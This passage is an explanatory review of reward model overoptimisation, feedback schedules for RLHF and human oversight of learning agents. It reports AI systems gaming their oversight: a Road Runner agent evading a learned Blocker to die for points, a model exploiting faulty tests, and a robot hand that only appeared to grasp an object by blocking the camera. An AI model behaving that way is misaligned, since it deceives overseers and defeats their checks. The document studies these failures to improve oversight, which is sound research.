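Gao and colleagues studied how true quality changes as a policy trains on a fixed reward model. This required more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the true objective. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on up to 90,000 of these labels. The researchers then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and recorded the gold model's scores for the results.

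The true reward rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's reward to zero. Under reinforcement learning, the curve followed

true reward = d × (α − β ln d).

The constant α determines how much the policy gains early on, and β determines how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, the formula d × (α − βd) fit better. The researchers chose it from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is also purely empirical, and it probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

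The following illustration uses α = 1 and β = 0.3. Its proxy column assumes that the reward model's score rises by 1 for each unit of d, because Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores rose roughly linearly.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| 15 | 225 | 15 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 400 | 20 | 2.0 |
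| 28 | 784 | 28 | 0.0 |
| 35 | 1,225 | 35 | −2.3 |

The true reward peaks at about 3.1 near d = 10.3 and falls back to zero near d = 28, while the proxy score keeps rising.

Changing α and β moves the peak but does not change the curve's shape. If x is the distance as a multiple of the peak distance, the true reward as a fraction of its peak is x × (1 − ln x). At twice the peak distance, a policy has lost 39 percent of its gain, and at 2.7 times the peak distance it has lost all of it. In runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Under this law, a run that peaked at step 1,000 would lose all its gain by about step 2,700, and further training would make the policy worse than it was at the start. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, so a somewhat late check would do little harm.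 Stopping anywhere between steps 680 and 1,360 would keep at least 94 percent of the best result.

Some of the gap between the proxy and the true reward comes from noise. A policy trained to score highly also produces answers that the reward model overrates by chance. If half the variation in the scores is noise, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better than average. With ordinary noise like this, the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers that differ too much from the reward model's training data.

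Larger reward models had a smaller β. In the illustration, cutting β from 0.3 to 0.25 would move the peak from d = 10.3 to d = 20 and raise it from 3.1 to 5.0. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A KL penalty didn't improve the true reward at any given distance and had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues suspected that this depended on their settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. This differs from Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks exploited flawed rewards more, but Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes. They also warned that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might not follow this pattern.

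The law also fits methods that train without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely relative to the starting policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true score for such methods and found the same curve, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The comparisons themselves evidently act as the fixed proxy, even without a separate reward model.

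Even when average quality changes smoothly, particular behaviours can suddenly go wrong. Reward hacking, for instance, rose rapidly in Beigi and colleagues' programming run.

### How far a fixed set of labels can go

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model a prompt as a choice among many answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve. If people compare M pairs and the policy may move at most K nats, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

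σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the spread of true rewards among answers, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities limits the result. If K is smaller, the policy does not learn all it could from the labels. If K is larger, moving the policy further guarantees no additional gain and risks overoptimisation. Designers should therefore let K grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. With p set to 1 for simplicity, 100,000 comparisons support about 12.2 nats and a million support 14.5, an increase of 2.3 nats for ten times as many labels.

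In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 labels to much smaller reward models. For the smallest, the square root of ln M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best true reward, against 80.3 percent for the square root of M. Plain ln M explained 99.0 percent, so the exact formula is less certain than the general finding that returns diminish steeply. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training one.

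The pairs in this model are chosen without any knowledge of which answers are good, so the steep diminishing returns apply to feedback collected once. An improved policy writes better answers, and comparisons between those answers provide information that another hundred thousand comparisons between mediocre answers may not. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work.

### Collecting labels in rounds

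Gao and colleagues did use their law to estimate what periodic feedback could add. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the true reward becomes

d × (α − β ln d + β ln k).

In the illustration, a policy that reached d = 28 on one reward model gained nothing. Four stages of 7 units, each with a new reward model, would gain 2.9 per stage and 11.7 in total. The total gain is proportional to the logarithm of the number of stages, so going from one stage to two adds as much as going from four to eight. The formula can't hold for an unlimited number of stages, because the reward would grow forever, and Gao and colleagues expected it to break down when the stages became short. It also assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first, which may require a full set of new labels every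 time.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic worked in rounds, collecting fresh comparisons on its current models and updating its reward models and policies about once a week. The paper calls this "online" training, although Anthropic retrained a new model in each round instead of continuing with the old one. Because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, Anthropic gave crowdworkers several versions at once, from different rounds and different points within a run. The crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained on the original, static data. This is older evidence about much weaker models, but people both labeled the training data and judged the resulting models, which is rare among these studies.

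Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of iterated RLHF. In each round, the latest policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one. They then trained a new reward model on these choices and trained a policy with 410 million parameters against that reward model for 6,000 steps. They ran most versions eight times with different random seeds.

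Overoptimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its start, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between the proxy and the true reward remained after the fourth. When the researchers compared the full range of scores from the two models, the mismatch grew again at large distances in every round, even when the averages were close.

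More data could explain part of this progress. The best results came from training each reward model on all the labels so far, so the fourth model had four times as many as the first. But Wolf and colleagues also trained each reward model on only the 1,000 newest labels. The fourth-round policy still did much better than the first-round policy, though less well than with all the labels. Since the number of labels was the same in each round, the improvement must have come from which answers were labeled. This supports the explanation that a reward model fails on unfamiliar text and that labeling the current policy's text fixes the problem.

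Wolf and colleagues also compared three starting points for each new round: the initial policy, the latest policy, and a point partway between the two. Restarting from the initial policy was the most reliable. Continuing from the latest policy didn't undo overoptimisation from the early rounds, and average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Prolonged training had probably narrowed the policy's range of answers so much that it rarely produced better ones to learn from. Starting partway between the two led to steady improvement on average, especially with a larger reward model, but did not fix the worst cases.

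Repairing the reward model did not repair a policy that had already trained on the faulty one, which complicates the case for correcting the objective during a run. Similarly, Beigi and colleagues' model could still exploit its old tests after they fixed its reward. In the most reliable form of periodic feedback, developers discard the policy's training each round and keep only the labels. This is closer to a series of short runs, each with a better objective, than to one long run that people steer. Developers still find errors earlier than they would in a single long run, but they have to repeat the policy training every round.

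### Updating after every batch

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared all three schedules directly and tried to avoid the burden of restarting. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model on up to 200,000 prompts, in batches of 64, with one comparison per prompt. A simulator, rather than people, judged the answers. It was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It picked between answers at random, and the higher an answer scored relative to the other, the more likely it was to be picked. The researchers measured quality by how often the simulator preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's on 1,000 new prompts.

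| Schedule | Policy that writes the compared answers | What happens after new labels | Labels between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time | The starting policy | One reward model learns from all the labels, then one policy trains on it | All of them |
| Periodic | The policy from the last round | Both models train again from their starting points on all labels so far | 25,600 |
| Continuous | The policy after the latest batch | Both models change slightly | 64 |

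With shorter periods, the compared answers come from a more recent policy, so the labels apply to text closer to what the next stage of training will produce. Asghari and colleagues state that the advantage of periodic feedback over one-time feedback grows as the period shrinks.

The amount of computation grows too, because each round trains on every label collected so far. With eight equal rounds, the reward models process 4.5 times as many labels as a single model that sees each label once. With 80 rounds they process about 40 times as many, and with a round after every batch, more than 1,500 times. Policy training repeats in the same way. The continuous procedure avoids this by adjusting the existing models a little after each batch. It also gets more examples from each judgement. The policy writes sixteen answers to a prompt and the simulator compares only two, but the updated reward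 model then picks further good and bad examples from all sixteen.

Models trained with earlier algorithms that made small continuous updates improved for a while and then collapsed. Engineers could return to a version from before the collapse or slow the learning down, but both gave worse results. The algorithm from Asghari and colleagues reinforces an answer by the reward model's probability that it beats its rival, minus one half, so an answer with a 60 percent chance of winning gets +0.1 and its rival gets −0.1. They prevented the collapse by adding the same small positive number to both values.

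A fourth procedure also used continuous feedback but chose its questions better. The reward model had 100 extra output networks, and the algorithm asked the simulator about the pair of answers on which their predictions varied most. For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, it would compare "positive" with "Neutral" rather than "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." Christiano and colleagues had tried a similar idea in 2017 with mixed results. It probably worked better here partly because all the candidate answers came from the current policy, so the algorithm couldn't ask about situations the policy no longer encountered.

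With this procedure, fewer than 20,000 labels gave the same quality as 200,000 labels collected at the start. Periodic feedback and plain continuous feedback also did much better than one-time feedback as labels accumulated, but the tenfold saving was measured for the version that chooses its questions. We also can't use this result to compare continuous with periodic feedback at 20,000 labels, because each round of the periodic procedure took 25,600 labels, and until the first round ended it was still collecting answers from the starting policy.

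Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would match a billion collected at the start, a thousandfold reduction. They measured the tenfold reduction, but they obtained this larger figure by fitting a curve to each method's results and extending it. For the method that collects all its labels at the start, they extended the curve to 5,000 times as many labels as they had used.

### When one round of labels is enough

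One-time collection remains attractive because it is cheap and simple. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives general reasons to learn from existing data: new interaction can be expensive or dangerous, and large existing datasets may generalise better. Cost matters most for agents that do long tasks, because each new comparison requires the agent to complete a task at least twice. For this reason, *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents without live interaction. A starting model attempts each task several times, another model scores the attempts, and direct preference optimisation trains the agent on about 21,000 pairs of good and bad attempts.

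A fixed set of labels also makes experiments easier to repeat. Two teams can train on the same comparisons and know that any difference in results comes from their methods. With continuous feedback, changing the policy changes what reviewers are asked, so repeating an experiment faithfully requires new answers from the same reviewers. A fixed reward can't shift while the policy trains on it, which removes one cause of instability, although the overoptimisation law shows that the true reward can still decline.

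Theory gives some conditions under which one-time labels are enough. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, studies how many comparisons a reward model needs to identify the best answer to each prompt, even if it gets the other answers' probabilities wrong. Under certain assumptions, the expected loss from picking the wrong answer shrinks exponentially as one-time labels accumulate. Each tenfold reduction in the loss then takes a fixed number of extra labels, rather than the tenfold increase in total labels needed under older guarantees for matching the whole policy. In a small simulation with six possible answers, the loss fell quickly over 1,000 comparisons, and an exponential curve fitted it better than the older rate.

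The main assumptions are that the reward model can represent the true reward exactly, that the best answer beats every alternative by a clear margin, and that the starting policy can produce it. The speed also depends on how easily the labels distinguish the true reward from a wrong one. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the best wrong reward fits the comparisons only slightly worse, with a training loss 0.1 higher, Kang's bound requires about 214,000 extra labels for each tenfold reduction. Exponential convergence can therefore be slow, although real performance may be much better than the bound.

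*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives an error bound for tasks of several steps. The bound's main term is proportional to H² × √(C/n), where H is the number of steps, n is the number of comparisons, and C measures how poorly the data cover what the best policy would do. Keeping the same guarantee requires 100 times as many comparisons if C is 100 times larger, and 16 times as many if the task is twice as long. C is small for a language model that already writes good answers to short questions fairly often, but large for an agent that has never completed a long task. Labels on that agent's early failures will provide little information about success.

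Designers who collect labels only once can also allow for what the labels leave out. Chen and colleagues describe a method that fits the reward model to the comparisons but, among models that fit about equally well, favours the one that predicts the least improvement. This discourages the policy from pursuing rewards that the data barely support. When new labels are coming in, the method instead favours optimistic reward models. The policy then tries answers with high predicted rewards, and the next comparisons correct any mistakes, so optimism is safe here only if someone evaluates those answers.

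The theory and experiments support collecting human feedback only once when the starting policy already produces good answers, training doesn't change it much, and the labels express what the designers want. Long runs that develop new abilities don't meet the first two conditions, and no amount of data on old behaviour can show that the third holds.

### Fewer labels and earlier detection

Most of these studies measure how many labels a method needs to reach a given quality. The argument for interactive feedback also depends on whether people discover a wrong objective sooner, and a method can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

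Gao and colleagues distinguish a reward model's errors in predicting labels from errors in the labels themselves, which can misrepresent what people want, for example when raters approve an answer that only looks correct. Their experiments capture only prediction errors, as do any in which a gold model both gives the labels and grades the result, such as those of Wolf and colleagues and of Asghari and colleagues. Fresh labels correct prediction errors without anyone having to notice them. If the labels themselves are wrong, a method that learns from a tenth as many labels also learns the mistake from a tenth as many, and reviewers have less time to notice it.

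The comparison of schedules by Asghari and colleagues also leaves out much of the harm from finding an error late. For one-time feedback, they saved the policy at intervals and kept the version that scored highest on the simulator, so their results could not show the full decline that the overoptimisation law describes. This is a fair way to compare label counts, but it gives one-time feedback a reliable check on the true objective during training, which a designer with a wrong objective doesn't have.

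Choosing the most informative questions could make some faults harder to see. The algorithm selects answers on which its 100 output networks make different predictions. If the labels have taught all the networks the same mistake, their predictions will agree, and the algorithm will be unlikely to select the affected answers for review. A team could guard against this by using a few of its labels on the highest-scoring answers, as Gajcin and colleagues did with episodes.

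A reviewer who compares two answers from the same policy also can't penalise a fault that both share. If every answer has become far too long, choosing the better of two long answers gives the reward model no information about length. Pairing a current answer with one from an older policy would expose the change. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 refinement that draws the two answers from successive policies for statistical efficiency. Successive policies may be too similar to reveal a slow drift, though, so the starting policy would be a better comparison for detecting it.

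## Studies of human teachers: how much feedback people can give, and when

Most of the experiments so far used a program in place of human reviewers, but people react late, change their standards and lose concentration. Researchers have measured some of these limits by studying people as they teach machines live, mostly on small tasks with one teacher at a time. A team can use these measurements to estimate how fast it can train before its reviewers fall behind.

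The form of the feedback determines what a person has to notice and do. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) include the teacher's knowledge and exhaustion in their formal description of a piece of feedback, because the same button press can mean something different when the teacher is tired.

### Signals of approval

The simplest live feedback is a button for "good" and another for "bad". In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER, a method that learns from these signals alone, with no reward from the environment. The agent keeps a model that predicts how much approval the person will give each action in each situation. When the person presses a button, the agent adjusts the model to reduce the error in its prediction. At every step it takes the action with the highest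 predicted approval.

A TAMER agent doesn't add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assume that the person's feedback already accounts for long-term effects. Someone watching the boat race could disapprove of the first turn into the lagoon, even though the game would later award points for it. The agent also needs little deliberate exploration. If a person keeps disapproving of an action, its predicted approval drops until another action looks better. Both features depend on the teacher's foresight, so they fail when the teacher doesn't know an action's value.

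The teacher has to keep watching but only needs to press a button occasionally. When the teacher gives no signal, the agent leaves its model unchanged, since the teacher may have looked away or left satisfied. Lay users trained agents on two tasks this way, and these agents reached a good policy in far fewer attempts than agents that learned on their own.

Late reactions are a problem when the agent acts quickly. According to Knox and Stone, people can label individual actions when they are several seconds apart, but not when the agent takes several a second. TAMER therefore divides each feedback signal among recent actions according to how likely each one was to have prompted it. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) describes an action's label as the sum of the credit it gets from all later signals.

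Suppose a robot acts five times a second and people take between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds to react, with all delays in that range equally likely. A button press worth +1 could refer to any of three actions, so each gets 1/3. If the person presses again 0.2 seconds later, the two presses together give four actions 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The middle two are the most likely targets, but the outer two also get some credit, even though the person may not have meant them. Designers could slow the task down to avoid this, but Knox and Stone warn that doing so may change its character, and some tasks, such as flying a helicopter, can't be slowed.

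### Feedback relative to the current policy

Knox and Stone suspected that teachers raise their standards as an agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with online participants who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. Depending on the participant, the dog at first walked straight through the forbidden squares, took a safe but roundabout route, or took the best route. In the final round every dog took the roundabout route, and the researchers compared participants' scores, from −50 to 50, for its first step.

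People gave the step an average score of +9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been taking that same route, and −10.8 if it had been good. Individual scores varied widely, but the difference between the bad dog and the other two was statistically significant. A score therefore depends on what the teacher has come to expect as well as on how good the action is.

COACH, the method that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this result, interprets feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage. This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the action and then follows its current policy, minus the total it can expect from following its current policy throughout. Suppose three routes are worth 0, 5 and 10. While the agent nearly always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of +5. Once it nearly always takes the best route, the middle one has an advantage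 of −5. The feedback f enters the update directly:

change in the policy's parameters = α × f × ∇ ln π(a | s).

Here α is the learning rate, and the last term is the direction of parameter change that makes action a more likely in situation s. Praise moves the parameters in that direction, and criticism moves them the opposite way.

MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it made between 6 and 24 decisions during a teacher's reaction time of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. COACH credits the feedback to a decision a fixed number of steps back. Decisions before that one get a smaller share, and the teacher can choose whether that share shrinks quickly or slowly for earlier decisions.

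Relative feedback requires less of the teacher's attention because an action's advantage shrinks toward zero as the agent adopts it, so the teacher can stop praising it. Under TAMER, but not under relative feedback, praise that tapers off can make the agent unlearn what it has learned. However, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three types of feedback, including the advantage feedback it was designed for. They proposed a variant that provably converges for all three.

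Shifting standards matter more in a long training run. A teacher who compares each version of a policy with the previous one may accept a slow decline, because no version looks much worse than the last.

### Blocking dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play Atari games and block any catastrophic action before it took effect. The person substituted a safe action, and the agent learned from a penalty through its ordinary reinforcement-learning updates. The researchers slowed the game so that the person could react in time.

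After 4.5 hours, a classifier called the Blocker, which had learned to imitate the person's decisions, took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose events to treat as catastrophes: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the death rate in Road Runner fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

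Penalties without blocking did much worse. The agent never completely stopped causing catastrophes, even when the penalty was larger than anything it could gain in the game. In Pong, the probability that a trained agent would choose a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. The rate of attempts fell only when the researchers switched learning off, so they concluded that further training was making the agent forget. If this happens in other systems, a correction that works halfway through a run may not last until the end.

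In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at a precise moment, because it then repeats part of the easy first level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, long after the person had left, the agent found another way, which was to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked unlike the others, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to block it, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

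After watching the videos, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels on 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell by a factor of 20. This is a small but clear case of a fault that appeared after the feedback had stopped, and that people could recognise and largely correct when they looked again.

### Why watching gets more expensive

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time needed to train a Blocker as

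time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, labelling took 0.8 seconds per observation, and the untrained agent made a catastrophic attempt once every 166 observations on average, so collecting 120 examples comes to about 4.4 hours. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and catastrophic attempts became about 600 times rarer, at roughly one in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from the trained agent would take about 110 days of uninterrupted labelling, or more than 440 six-hour working days.

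The estimated human time is higher for faults that only a skilled agent can reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents of that period might have needed 100 million frames to visit all the rooms with ledges they could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that this would take a year or more of human time, though at 0.8 seconds a frame it would take about two and a half years. More efficient learning algorithms would reduce the number of frames, but they could also increase the human labour, because an agent that quickly learns to avoid a fault provides fewer examples of it.

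Teaching an agent to play even a tiny game takes a lot of human time. In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had people teach agents to play Pac-Man on a five-by-five board with two pieces of food and one ghost. A run took 1.5 hours on average. A larger board would have taken about 11 times as long, or 17 hours, which they considered impractical for human studies. To limit how much people had to concentrate, they asked for feedback on only 1 percent of steps by default.

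### Correcting a robot by hand

Most robot arms yield when a person pushes them, then return to their planned path because their objective hasn't changed. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) treated the push as evidence that the robot's objective was wrong, and updated the objective while the robot was still doing the task.

Their robot scores a path by a weighted sum of features, such as how close a cup stays to the table and how upright it is. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and takes the result as the path the person wanted. It then updates its weights and replans:

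new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path).

Suppose α is 1 and a downward push raises the closeness feature from 0.2 to 0.6. The weight on closeness then rises by 0.4. But if the push also tilts the cup and lowers the uprightness feature from 0.9 to 0.7, the weight on uprightness falls by 0.2, which the person didn't intend. So the researchers tried a second version that updates only the weight on the feature that changed most, in this case closeness.

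The method assigns the force to the moment of contact, without separately adjusting for reaction time, and spreads its effect along the path. A slightly late push therefore still improves the rest of the task, but it can't undo a coffee spill that has already happened.

In the first of two studies, ten people corrected a seven-jointed robot arm on three 15-second tasks. They used less force and spent less time pushing when the arm learned from their corrections than when it only yielded to them, and its path was closer to the one they wanted. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of the task 5.1 when it learned and 1.7 when it only yielded, but they found it no more predictable. The second study, with twelve people, compared the two update rules. When two weights were wrong, changing one feature at a time produced a better objective. When only one weight was wrong, this rule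 did better on the cup's angle but worse on its height above the table. The choice of rule made no significant difference to how much force people used or how long they spent pushing.

These corrections took seconds, but they required an attentive person within arm's reach. The researchers also showed participants the correct path beforehand and gave the robot the right list of features. The studies therefore show that people can correct wrong weights during a task, but not that a push could add a consideration the designers had left out.

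### Taking over the controls

People training real robots now often take over when the robot gets into trouble. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two methods for learning from these takeovers. HIL-SERL stores the person's corrections with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, and trains on both sets. RLIF gives the robot a negative reward at the moment the person steps in, so it can learn even from people who control the robot badly, as long as they notice when the robot is going wrong. The learning algorithm still has to work out which earlier actions led to the trouble.

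In most of these systems, the operator has to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives all three jobs to a second agent, which learns alongside the policy, and keeps the person as a backstop. This takes less of the operator's attention, but it is safe only if the second agent also recognises kinds of trouble it hasn't seen before, which the early Road Runner Blocker failed to do.

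### How often a teacher should intervene

More feedback isn't always better, even when it takes no human effort and is nearly always right. In *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022) trained simulated arms of two robots, the small humanoid NAO and the industrial KUKA, to reach arbitrary targets. An automated teacher checked whether the last movement had taken the hand further from the target. If so, the agent undid the movement and tried another. The researchers varied the probability that the teacher checked a given movement, called the ask likelihood, and compared eleven values from 0 to 0.99 with 20 agents each.

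The table gives the ask likelihood with the lowest failure rate, and the difference in percentage points between that rate and the failure rate of agents without a teacher. "Early" means the point when the fastest agents' failure rate had fallen to 50 percent, or to 10 percent for the two-joint NAO arm.

| Simulated arm | Best early in training | Best result reached in the whole run |
|---|---|---|
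| NAO, 2 joints | 0.3 (24 points lower) | 0.7 and above (4 points lower, no failures) |
| NAO, 4 joints | 0.99 (50 points lower) | No significant benefit; 0.9 and above did worse |
| KUKA, 2 joints | No significant benefit; 0.6 and above did worse | 0.3 (5 points lower) |
| KUKA, 4 joints | 0.6 (29 points lower) | No significant benefit; 0.99 did slightly worse |
| KUKA, 7 joints | 0.2 (32 points lower) | 0.5 (7 points lower) |

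No single frequency of checks was best for every arm, and the best one usually changed during training. Frequent checks could greatly slow learning. When the fastest seven-joint agents had reached a failure rate of 10 percent, agents with an ask likelihood of 0.99 had a failure rate about 81 percentage points higher than agents with no teacher. They later did slightly better than the agents with no teacher.

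Harnack and colleagues suggest that a teacher who undoes nearly every bad movement makes training too easy, because the agent rarely gets into bad positions and doesn't learn to recover from them without a teacher, as it must during the test. For an untrained agent, the best early feedback frequencies reduced the failure rate only modestly, to between 78 and 95 percent of the rate without help. In a trial on the two-joint KUKA arm, the researchers started with no feedback, then raised the likelihood of asking the teacher to 0.5 and later to 0.99. Over the whole run, this schedule did better than never checking or checking almost every movement, despite a brief setback at each switch.

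The study used no human teachers and the reward was correct from the start, so it measures how quickly agents learn a known task, not how quickly people discover a wrong objective. It does suggest that designers should separate watching from intervening. People can watch as often as they like without making training easier for the agent, but constantly rescuing it can leave it dependent on help.

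### A reviewing budget

Suppose 20 reviewers check an agent's work for a fault that, once it has appeared, occurs in 1 task in 1,000, and that they always recognise. If each works six hours a day and takes 15 minutes per task, together they can review 480 tasks a day. Their chance of seeing the fault in n random tasks is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95 percent at about 3,000 tasks, or 6.2 days of reviewing. If the fault is present from the start of a ten-day run, they will almost certainly find it before the run ends. If faster computers complete the same training in one day, they can review only 480 tasks in that time, and their chance of seeing the fault falls to 38 percent. As in the speed-times-interval condition, training ten times faster has the same effect as checking a tenth as often.

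Reviewers have even less time to catch faults that appear late. If a fault first appears 70 percent of the way through, they have a 76 percent chance of seeing it before the end of the ten-day run, but only 13 percent in the one-day run. In the ten-day run, the team could save effort for later by using 10 reviewers for the first seven days and about 43 for the last three. The total labour would be the same, and the chance of catching the late fault would rise to about 96 percent. Christiano and colleagues collected most of their comparisons early because they were teaching a reward from scratch, but a team that wants to find late errors in a nearly correct reward needs more reviews near the end.

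Seeing a fault once may also not be enough to correct it. The Pong Blocker learned from 120 labelled catastrophes. If a fault appeared in 1 task in 1,000, the 20 reviewers would need 250 days to find 120 examples by checking random tasks, so after the first sighting they would have to search for similar cases or write a correction by hand.

### Trading speed for oversight

A team with a one-day run can slow it down, hire more reviewers, choose which tasks the reviewers see, or have them judge less of each task. The table applies these choices to the example, with the fault present from the start.

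| Choice | Chance of seeing the fault | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 38% | 1 day |
| Slow the run to match the reviewers | 95% | 6.2 days |
| Use 125 reviewers instead of 20 | 95% | 1 day |
| Select tasks in which the fault is ten times as common | 99% | 1 day |
| Review two-minute extracts, with the fault visible throughout each faulty task | 97% | 1 day |
| Review two-minute extracts, with the fault visible only for a moment | 38% | 1 day |

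Slowing the run is the most dependable choice, because it doesn't require the team to know anything about the fault. Saunders and colleagues slowed their games for the first 4.5 hours. They warned that some real tasks are too fast for anyone to intervene, and that slowing others could make learning impractically slow. A team can instead pause the run and review tasks carried out by a saved policy. One pause long enough for 3,000 reviews adds 6.2 days. Four such pauses add 25 days, but they let the team find a fault that appears early before the rest of the run builds on it.

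Adding reviewers keeps the run fast but needs more than six times as many people. This is feasible for tasks anyone can judge but much harder for tasks that need specialists. Automated reviewers could do some of the work, as the Blocker did. It applied 4.5 hours of human judgement to a much longer run, and in Pong it worked on agents it hadn't been trained on. Its failure in Road Runner is a reason to keep some people reviewing for the whole run.

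Selecting tasks saves the most review time in the example. If the fault occurs in 1 selected task in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 300 reviews, or less than four hours. In Saunders and colleagues' formula, the difference between 4.4 hours and 110 days came entirely from how often catastrophes appeared among the observations. They suggested that people could take a break while the agent is in familiar situations and return when it approaches a new one, or that software could block unfamiliar actions until a person has checked them. They didn't test either idea, and they noted that the selection must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

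A team can protect itself against a bad selection method by reviewing some tasks at random. If the method never selects a task that contains the fault, reviewers who see only selected tasks will never find the fault. If they spend half their time on random tasks, they still have a 21 percent chance of finding it within the day. When the method works, dividing their time this way lowers their chance from 99 to 93 percent, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

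Having reviewers judge short extracts instead of whole tasks helps them catch only some faults. People compared the short clips in the 2017 robot experiments within seconds, but a short clip can't show whether an hour of work was sound. In the example, reviewers can judge 3,600 two-minute extracts a day instead of 480 whole tasks. If a fault is visible throughout a task, such as a rude tone, reviewing more of them raises the chance of seeing it to 97 percent. If the fault lasts only a moment, a random extract has a 2 in 15 chance of including it, which cancels the gain from reviewing 7.5 times as many. A contradiction between the beginning and end of a task may not appear in any extract.

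All of these figures hold only if reviewers recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, the 6.2 days become 12.5, and their chance of finding the fault in the one-day run falls from 38 to 21 percent.

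## Experiments on whether reviewers catch the error

Extra reviewing can make up for a reviewer who occasionally misses a fault, but not for one who cannot see it at all. In the second case it can even do harm, because the policy learns from whatever the reviewer approves. Researchers have tested whether people and automated reviewers catch such faults, mostly by comparing their verdicts with correct answers that the reviewers did not have.

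### A hand that seemed to hold the object

OpenAI gave an early example in 2017, when it announced work by Christiano and colleagues. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from video. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

This can happen without any plan to deceive. The reviewers approved both real and apparent grasps, and an untrained hand is much more likely to produce an apparent grasp by chance. Suppose it lines up with the camera in 1 attempt in 20 and picks up the object in 1 in 1,000. Reviewers would then approve lining up 50 times as often as grasping, so training would mostly reinforce lining up.

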